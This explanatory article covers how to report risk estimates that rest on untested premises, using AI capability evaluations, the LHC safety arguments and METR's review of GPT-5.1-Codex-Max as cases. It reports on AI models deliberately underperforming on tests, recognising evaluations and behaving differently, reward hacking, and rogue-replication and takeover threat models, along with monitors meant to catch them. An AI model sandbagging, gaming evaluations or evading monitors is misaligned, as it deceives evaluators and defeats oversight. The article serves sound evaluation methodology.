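# Reporting probability estimates that rest on untested premises in AI evaluations

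## What it means for a probability to rest on an untested premise

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The result is usually a number, such as a score, a failure rate, or a probability of some harm. The number means what readers think it means only if certain other statements are true, for instance that the grading was correct. These statements are the evaluation's premises, and a premise is untested if the evaluator relied on it without checking it.

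Take an invented case. An evaluator wants to know how dangerous a new model would be in the hands of someone who breaks into company networks. She builds 10,000 simulated networks and has the model attack each of them once, and it gets into 100. Her report gives a 1% chance of harm per attack, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. Four premises stand behind that figure:

- The tasks represent the danger: real networks are about as hard to get into as the simulated ones.
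- The model did its best.
- The scoring is right: the program that counts break-ins counts all the real ones and nothing else.
- The model behaves in use as it does in the test.

She checked none of them, and her confidence interval covers none of them.

All four can fail in practice, or at least worry experts. On the tasks, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that claims about a system often don't match what the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) measures. For example, an evaluator might measure accuracy on maths problems and then claim to have measured mathematical reasoning.

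The premise about effort can be circular. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It used test results to argue that a model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to scheme against its developers. The outside reviewers who wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objected that even a little strategic awareness would let a model do badly on those very tests on purpose, and would give it a reason to. So the low scores show inability only to someone who already assumes it. (This is an objection to the argument. The reviewers did not catch the model underperforming.)

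Scoring errors sometimes surface after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a list of corrections, including one to its score on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web. Anthropic lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved cheating detector flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined whether four models would sabotage safety research, but also tested whether they could tell an evaluation from real deployment. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic concedes that Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell the two apart even when it doesn't say so. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and the post's author agrees with Anthropic that the effect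 on the results has so far been small.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

The evaluator's 1% is a conditional estimate: it holds only if the premises are true. An unconditional estimate also counts the chance that they are false. The law of total probability connects the two. Write H for harm and A for "all four premises are true". Then

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

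where P(H | A) is the probability of H given A. In words: take the chance of harm in each of the two cases, weight it by the chance of that case, and add.

The test supplies only P(H | A), so the other quantities have to come from judgement or other evidence. Suppose the evaluator's credence in the premises, her degree of belief that all four are true, is 80%. (A 5% doubt about each would give her a credence of at least 80%, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the four doubts, whether or not the premises are independent.) Suppose also that she can estimate the chance of harm if a premise failed only roughly, as somewhere between 1% and 30%.

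Low end: 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.010

High end: 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.068

Her unconditional estimate runs from 1.0% to 6.8%. At the high end, 6.0 of the 6.8 percentage points come from the case in which a premise fails, about which her test produced no data. The high end is also sensitive to her credence in the premises, dropping to about 2.5% at 95% credence and climbing to 15.5% at 50%. To keep it under 2%, she would need to be about 97% sure of her premises. The smaller the conditional estimate, the more the premise-failure term dominates the total, which is why the formula matters so much for very small risks such as those of the Large Hadron Collider.

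### Why more test runs don't help

The usual confidence interval covers only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of tasks or trials. For a rate p measured over n independent runs, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. If the rate is 1%, the margin is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 runs and about 0.02 with a million, so with a million runs the evaluator can report an interval from 0.98% to 1.02%.

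The range is still 1.0% to 6.8%, because neither P(A) nor P(H | not A) depends on the number of runs, n. If the model held back in the first 10,000 runs, it will presumably hold back in the next 990,000, and she will have measured its performance while holding back ten times more precisely.

Evaluators have only recently begun to report sampling error carefully. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gave them formulas that treat a test's questions as a draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) take up the same idea for NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's announcement of their work, *New Report*, explains that a single accuracy figure can be used to estimate either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, or generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar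 questions. The interval around generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for the choice of questions, so some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

That is a gain, because it forces an evaluator to state an assumption that she would otherwise make silently. But even the wider interval covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and it is still a premise that those questions represent the danger. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) describe this limit more generally in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). A statistical analysis with a single model quantifies only the part of the uncertainty that shows up in the variability of the data, under the sampling scheme that the model assumes, and assessors have to add the rest afterwards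 by judgement.

### How a premise can fail

An untested premise may well be true, and the evaluator thinks hers probably are. If she checks all four and finds them true, she can go back to 1%. If she finds one of them false, she has to drop the 1% and work with the range from 1% to 30%. Until she checks, her range is 1.0% to 6.8%.

How a premise fails also matters, because some failures bias the result in a known direction. If the model held back, its true success rate is at least as high as the measured one. The 1% is then a lower bound, which is why the failure range in the example starts there. Cheating that a grader misses raises a score, so Anthropic knew that correcting its BrowseComp score could only lower it. But knowing the direction of the bias doesn't tell you its size. In a second BrowseComp setup, with several copies of the model working together, the new detector flagged eleven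 solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, so disallowing all eleven solutions would have overcorrected the score.

Other failures make the result uninformative. Suppose the model recognises the simulated networks as a test and acts differently against real ones, in ways nobody can specify. The measured rate then puts no limit on the real rate, so the failure range becomes 0% to 100%. With the same 80% credence, the unconditional estimate now runs from 0.8% to 20.8%. Evidence from elsewhere, such as records of the model's behaviour in actual use, might narrow that range, but repeating the same test wouldn't.

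One failure can be of both kinds, depending on the question. If a model hides its ability, its score is still a valid lower bound on what it can do, but may be worthless as evidence that it can't do more. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. If a capable model hiding its ability is as likely to get a low score as an incapable one, that ratio is one, and the low score doesn't change the odds. This is the reviewers' objection to the DeepMind safety case, expressed in terms of probability.

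### Direct and indirect uncertainty

Research on how experts communicate uncertainty has a vocabulary for these differences. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty about each of the three, using the example of a coin that somebody has flipped and covered. Whether the coin shows heads is a fact, and a probability of one half expresses the uncertainty about it. There is also uncertainty about the number, because one half may be off. A coin that lay heads-up before the flip lands heads about 51% of the time, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly does so only about 20% of the time. The uncertainty is about the science when the whole model of the coin may be wrong, for example because a trickster may have supplied a coin with two heads.

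In the network test, the fact is whether the next attack will succeed, the number is the success rate, and the science is the theory that a model's attacks on simulated networks during testing predict its attacks on real ones. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the number, but the premises are mostly part of the science.

Van der Bles and colleagues then separate two levels. Direct uncertainty is uncertainty about the quantity itself, which one states as a range or a probability. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the evidence behind the quantity, and usually takes the form of caveats or a quality rating. A forensic expert may testify that a randomly chosen person would match a DNA sample with a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is direct. How far to trust the "10 million" depends on the size and quality of the database and on possible contamination, and that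 is indirect. (Whether readers can keep the two levels apart is a matter for experiments.)

Doubt about an untested premise is normally first reported as indirect uncertainty, in a caveat near the end of the report. Applying the law of total probability turns it into direct uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a precedent in medicine, where experts judged how much bias each weakness of lower-quality studies might have caused and expressed those judgements as probability distributions. Adding these to the nominal confidence intervals made the intervals wider. This method requires readers to accept numbers that come from expert judgement. But leaving the doubt as a caveat can leave most of the uncertainty out of the estimate, because the part that is easy to quantify may be the smaller part. In migration statistics, for example, the error from unrepresentative samples or inaccurate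 answers is harder to quantify than the sampling error and may well exceed it.

### What the evaluator can report

She has three choices. The first is to report the conditional estimate, name its premises and say that she checked none of them. She would then give a 1% chance of harm per attack (0.8% to 1.2%), provided that the simulated networks resemble real ones, that the model performed as well as it could, and so on. Benford and colleagues require this form wherever assessors can't quantify a doubt. They point out that an assessor who doesn't mention such a doubt still makes an assumption about it, often that it has no effect on the answer. They also forbid calling it "minor" or "negligible", because anyone able to judge its size should have included it in the probability. Under EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, assessors should describe where each doubt left out of the number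 arises, why it is hard to quantify, what they assumed about it and what could reduce it. AI evaluators can now use published lists of premises for the same purpose.

Her second choice is to include the doubt in a single number or range, here 1.0% to 6.8%. Benford and colleagues recommend doing this for as many doubts as possible, since verbal caveats are ambiguous. An EFSA working group did so in *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, an assessment of mad cow disease. Its mathematical model covered the uncertainty about how much infectivity the gelatine from one infected animal would contain. The group then listed the doubts outside the model and agreed on an overall probability by consensus, using a scale that ties each verbal term to a numerical range ("extremely unlikely" means 1–5%). AI evaluators more often include doubts in a verbal estimate without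 giving a number. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", and called for deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

Folding has a drawback if the evaluator publishes only the total. A figure of 4% could come from a 1% conditional estimate, 80% credence in the premises and a 16% chance of harm if a premise fails, or it could be a measured rate with every premise checked. A reader who later learns that the premises were true should revise the figure to 1% in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second, but she can't tell from the total which case applies. The evaluator should therefore report the inputs as well.

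Finally, the evaluator can decline to give a number. Benford and colleagues suggest that assessors who feel very uncertain start from the full range of 0% to 100% and rule out any values that aren't credible. If they can't rule out any, they should report the question as inconclusive. Under that rule, the evaluator of the network test can still report a ceiling of 20.8%, even if the failure was uninformative. She would lose that ceiling if she couldn't assign any credence to her premises.

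Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment, good or bad, without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. The LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating this outcome as a procedural footnote when it should have raised an alarm. An inconclusive test leaves the probability of misalignment roughly where it was before the test, but a reader who sees only that Apollo found nothing egregious will probably count it as a pass.

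## The Large Hadron Collider: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, switched it on in 2008 to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some critics feared that a collision would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered with safety arguments that, if sound, leave almost no danger. Nearly all of the remaining risk therefore comes from the chance that the arguments are wrong, which makes the estimate of the collider's risk an extreme case of a conditional estimate.

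The worry is older than the LHC. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and people asked whether it might make black holes, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three possible disasters:

- A black hole forms and pulls in the matter around it.
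- Empty space turns out not to be in its lowest energy state. A collision tips it into a lower one, and the change spreads through the universe at the speed of light.
- A collision makes a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks (heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary matter). If it were stable and negatively charged, it could convert the atomic nuclei it met until the whole Earth was strange matter.

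### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than a collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so long ago. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report CERN commissioned before it started the LHC, estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth. That is equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about a hundred thousand times. Across the visible universe, cosmic ray collisions are equivalent to running it about 10³¹ times.

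Experimenters expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over RHIC's lifetime. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has tipped space into a lower-energy state. Jaffe and colleagues divided the first number by the second to get an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of this disaster at RHIC.

The bounds for strangelets are much weaker. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, derived their bounds from the observed rate of exploding stars, since a strangelet swept up into a star would make the star explode. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives their main bound as 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years of RHIC operation. The bounds that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the survival of the Moon range from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending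 on the assumptions.

Under some assumptions, the bounds fail altogether. If strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest relative to the colliding pair, then the Moon's survival is no evidence that RHIC is safe. If they also decay before they can reach a star but live longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, the bound from exploding stars fails too. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that both bounds could fail in these ways, but they think the required assumptions are unlikely.

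A bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. Kent stresses that these bounds are only the largest risks the evidence fails to exclude, and that the true risk may well be zero. But he also objects to treating the bounds as reassuring by themselves, since with six billion people alive, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 120 expected deaths. The first version of the RHIC review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the revised review dropped the phrase and left open what bound would be acceptable.

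### How the black-hole argument changed

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the premises of the safety argument about black holes changed. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might do so under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

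The 2008 report by Ellis and colleagues keeps evaporation as its first line of defence, but adds arguments for the case in which it fails. It also deals with a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays strike at high speed, so a black hole made by one might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two colliding beams could be slow enough to stay. The report therefore reasons in layers:

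1. Black holes made by the LHC would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have slowed down and stopped inside the Earth, by the billion, and they have had no visible effect.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, their growth would depend on how many dimensions space has. In some theories they would grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years. In others they would grow fast, but then cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs (dense, burnt-out stars), and astronomers can see white dwarfs that are still there.

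Ellis and colleagues conclude that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat". They give no probability.

### The risk given that the argument is sound

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked what a reader should believe after reading such a report. They argue that if a report gives a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) risk of catastrophe, that figure is conditional on the report's argument being sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be "the argument is sound". The law of total probability then applies as it did in the network test. The report gives only P(X | A), so the reader also has to find P(A), the chance that the argument has no serious flaw, and P(X | not A), the risk if it has one. Even if the argument implies that the catastrophe is impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero, P(X) can still be positive.

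Say the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. If the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

which is double the report's figure. If the risk given a flaw is one in a thousand, the total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

which is about a thousand times the report's figure. The report is the same in both cases, and so is its reliability. Only the reader's guess about what happens if it is wrong has changed.

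A flaw term that doubles a risk of 0.001%, as Ord and colleagues note, would move a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

To estimate P(A), they split an argument into three parts. Take the risk that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. The theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies it to this asteroid, using its measured position, speed and mass and leaving out, say, the pull of the other planets. The calculation works out the probability from the model. With T for "the theory is adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculation is correct",

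P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory, for example, is strictly false but still predicts the paths of asteroids well. The chance that the model is adequate depends on the theory, but "Probing the Improbable" assumes that calculation errors are equally likely whether or not the theory is adequate. If the theory, model and calculation each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the probability that the argument is sound, P(A), is about 0.997.

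Risk analysts usually distinguish parameter uncertainty (whether the measured mass is right) from model uncertainty (whether we can ignore the other planets). Here, both fall under the model. Ord and colleagues find the usual distinction too crude because it omits failures of the background theory and mistakes in the calculation. An analyst can vary every parameter and compare several models without noticing that they all share a wrong theory or the same software bug.

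Each of these failures has happened. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

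### How often scientific arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations.
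- About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and transcription errors.
- Audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of around 88%.

They infer from the retractions that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is rather optimistic. They infer from the dosing errors that one in a thousand is also a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a single simple calculation, allowing for the extra time that risk analysts have. A longer argument has more steps where an error can occur. The RHIC strangelet bound took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step gives a total chance of about 0.3%, far higher than the bound itself.

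None of these rates comes from safety arguments in physics, and "Probing the Improbable" concedes that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Many flaws are also harmless. Kent's own paper, for example, gave one of the bounds he criticised at twice its true value because he had copied it wrongly. He corrected the error in 2015, and it made no difference to his argument. If "flawed" means "contains any error", P(not A) is high, but P(X | not A) is low because it averages over all the harmless errors. If it means "contains an error that overturns the conclusion", P(not A) is lower and P(X | not A) is higher. A reader who takes P(not A) from the first definition and P(X | not A) from the second will overstate the total. If 1% of arguments contain an error and a tenth of those errors are fatal, the flaw term will be ten times too large.

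At least one error in the collider debate mattered. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival can't show that planets are rarely destroyed, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. This weakens the 2 × 10⁻³⁶ bound most, since nobody would be left to notice if space had changed its state here. By 2005, RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to derive a replacement bound of one natural catastrophe per billion years, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year.

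Ord and colleagues describe this as a flaw that was found and corrected. But Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that the correction also contains a fundamental error, because it works only if catastrophes could stop a planet from forming as easily as they destroy one that exists. A passing black hole, for example, would be gone before a planet could form.

### The risk if the argument fails

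P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is even harder to estimate because no data bear on it directly. Ord and colleagues instead start from the risk society might accept and work out how low P(X | not A) would have to be. If the limit for the LHC were 1,000 expected deaths, the overall probability of catastrophe would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, given a world population of 6.5 billion. If the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 in 10,000, which they consider generous, P(X | not A) could be at most 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument, and conclude that the 2008 report should not be the final word on safety.

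This puts the burden of proof on the collider's defenders, but someone who has very little idea what the risk is has no grounds for putting it above 0.15% either. When an argument fails, one can only fall back on the prior, the probability one would have given without it. The verdict on the LHC therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of prior. With the same 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, a prior of 1% gives 6,500 expected deaths, and a prior of one in a million gives less than one.

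The prior also depends on which part of the safety argument has failed. Jaffe and colleagues observe that the assumptions under which the cosmic-ray bounds fail do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Strange matter would still have to be stable in bulk and long-lived in small lumps, a collision would have to produce such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. There are theoretical reasons to doubt each of these conditions. The estimated risk should therefore stay low if a cosmic-ray bound is flawed, but there would be much less reason to consider it low if the theory itself were flawed.

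### Inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010) describes the same problem in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning. His example is an imagined election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. Confidence outside the argument, which allows for errors in producing the result, has to be lower, because programmers write fatal bugs and staff publish figures next to the wrong candidate's name more than once in a billion times.

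One objection is that an error is as likely to have made the figure too high as too low. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is extremely small, almost any other value is higher. Alexander replies that the incumbent's prior chance was 50%, and a flaw in the model removes the reason for moving so far from it. He adds that if someone hallucinated an angel who announced the same odds, nobody would accept them on the grounds that they were as likely to be too low as too high.

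He makes an exception for lotteries. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. His chance is therefore 10⁻⁹ with or without the flaw, and the formula gives a total of 10⁻⁹. The correction is large only where an argument has moved the estimate far from the prior. Someone who already thought it extremely improbable that a machine could destroy the Earth will treat the LHC more like Bob's lottery ticket than like the election.

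Another forum post, *Advancing Certainty*, argues that people who worry about overconfidence tend to overcorrect. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, who doubted that he could make a million statements as certain as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. That doubt doesn't justify setting a minimum for every probability estimate. As Ord and colleagues say, citing Yudkowsky, nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. To doubt a small estimate, a reader needs some reason to expect errors in the kind of argument that supports it.

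The correction might also seem to forbid every action, because no argument can completely exclude the possibility that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the expected losses cancel. This reply removes the inflated probability's effect on the decision but does not lower the probability itself. It also works less well for the collider, because critics can name a mechanism for disaster, though Kent allows that the experiments might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. Another complaint is that strict limits would halt progress. Kent replies that more research could have lowered the RHIC bounds considerably, and that a policy that proved unworkable could be revised.

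*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar objection about AI, "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates a decision. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

Ord and colleagues apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk estimate would rise to about 10⁻⁷ (0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶).

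### What a second argument adds

Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to make a flaw less likely. Analysts can test a model on smaller and more common accidents, where wrong predictions can be seen. Other people can repeat the calculations. A "blue team" can assess the risk as objectively as possible while a "red team" tries to show that the danger is real, and the two can take turns criticising each other's work. Ord and colleagues expect such methods to cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude in many cases, but give no data for this.

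They also recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion. Return to the case in which a one-in-a-billion risk became one in a million. Add a second argument that also gives one in a billion and also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. Suppose that either argument is enough if it is sound, and that the risk stays at one in a thousand if both fail. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail with a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, and the total is

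10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁹

The second argument has lowered the total about 500-fold. But if the arguments share some theory, a flaw in one might come with a flaw in the other in 10% of cases. Both would then fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the total would be about 10⁻⁷, only a tenfold reduction.

In practice, separate safety arguments usually aren't fully independent. Kent warns that the theoretical case against strangelets and the bounds from astronomy aren't, because the bounds rely on theory too. Repeated checks can also miss the same error. Johnson reports that an LHC magnet unit exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had missed a simple balance of forces, which four engineering reviews had also failed to catch. Reviewers may also have a stake in the answer. The 2008 LHC report had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. One of the five, John Ellis, later told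 *Physics World* that the safety reviews were a "foregone conclusion".

Dependence between the layers can also help, because the failure of the first makes the second more likely to hold. According to Ellis and colleagues, a black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong and black holes don't evaporate, they probably keep their charge as well, and the Earth would have trapped the ones that cosmic rays made.

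In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) later analysed a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They started by assuming that black holes never evaporate, and used the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars to set limits on what such black holes could do.

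## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: a risk estimate that takes the developer's statements as true

An outside evaluator of an AI model often needs facts that only the developer has, such as how it trained the model, whereas the cosmic-ray argument had public premises that any physicist could check. When METR assessed OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it sent OpenAI questions and published a table summarizing the answers next to the assumptions they supported. Under the table, METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true.

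METR assessed whether models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months could bring about either of two dangers. One was AI R&D automation, in which AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of humans and resist being shut down. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability, projected the measurement forward, and compared the projection with what the two dangers would require. It concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from models developed in that period was "very low" if progress stayed on trend, but it gave no probability.

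### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It measures this in four steps:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, mostly by timing contractors who complete it.
2. An AI agent, which is a model plus a program that lets it run commands and see the results, attempts the same tasks. Here there were 170, ranging from short software exercises to demanding AI research problems.
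3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. It repeats the fit on many resampled sets of tasks to get a confidence interval. Each set is a random draw from the original tasks with replacement, so some tasks appear twice and others not at all. (Statisticians call this a bootstrap.)

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

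For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate of h was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.8, and on that curve the model would complete a 20-hour task about 16% of the time. METR also scored by hand two tasks that it thinks would take a programmer more than 20 hours. The model and an early version of it made five attempts in total at each task, and all of them failed.

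The interval covers only sampling error, and it is wide largely because of the choice of tasks. All models are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise every model's horizon together. The comparison with GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, is therefore more reliable than either figure alone.

### Changing the scoring and the tasks

METR could test some of its premises with the data it already had. It used sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing a result under different premises to see how much the result changes.

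| What METR changed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 h 42 min |
| Counted reward hacks as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| Left out seven problematic tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Both | about 5 h 15 min |

A reward hack is a run in which the model gets a passing result by a route that the task doesn't allow. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks. METR's staff read all 27, judged 14 to be real and marked those as failures. The monitor had caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models, so it probably missed very few here. Any that it missed would have made the time horizon estimate too long, and overestimating the model's ability is the safer error in an argument that the model isn't dangerous.

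The seven problematic tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. METR found them by reading failed runs. It calls this procedure highly biased because reading only failures would never reveal a task that the model passed for a bad reason. Excluding the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

METR says that none of these results would alter its conclusion, though counting 14 runs as successes raises the upper end of the interval from about 6 hours to 10. But METR could not run the same check on OpenAI's statements, because it had no data from a case in which one of them was false.

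### What OpenAI told METR

METR's table has five assumptions. The last column below adds what METR's report describes by way of its own checks.

| Assumption | OpenAI's statement, in summary | METR's own check |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or otherwise make METR's result misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Read 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning |
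| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence | The measured abilities fit the trend in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | The same transcripts, and comparisons with earlier models |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results, and has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Tried two other agent programs and a large computing budget |
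| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and keeps some human oversight of security-critical functions | None described |
| The assumptions behind the projection are reasonable | Confidential | Chose one of them before seeing OpenAI's information |

The conclusion sets an upper limit on the model's ability, so it depends most on the statements that rule out a much higher true horizon. One is the assurance in the third row about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, time and training. If OpenAI had an undisclosed internal tool that tripled the model's horizon, the projection would start from a third of the true value. The statement that OpenAI didn't suppress any relevant abilities matters for the same reason. The fourth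 row matters less here because METR left most kinds of sabotage inside AI companies out of this assessment.

METR checked the obvious ways of eliciting better performance from the model. The estimated horizon fell below an hour with Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. A simple program that condenses the agent's earlier work also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, though METR couldn't run either alternative on exactly the same tasks as its usual program. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens (units of text) per attempt and saw only modest gains after 5 million. These checks make it less likely that METR missed an easy improvement, but they don't rule out that OpenAI had a better method of its own.

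The 81 transcripts are limited evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform. A monitor flagged seven for signs of deliberate underperformance, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. Even if the review missed nothing and the transcripts were independent, finding no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. METR draws no confident conclusions from such a small sample. The check also depends on OpenAI's statement, listed in the table, that it put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. If that statement is false, a clean transcript is not good evidence.

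Outsiders could have repeated some of the ability tests once the model was on sale, but they couldn't have checked how OpenAI trained the model, what in-house tools it had, or where it used the model internally. They also couldn't read the information behind the last row. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

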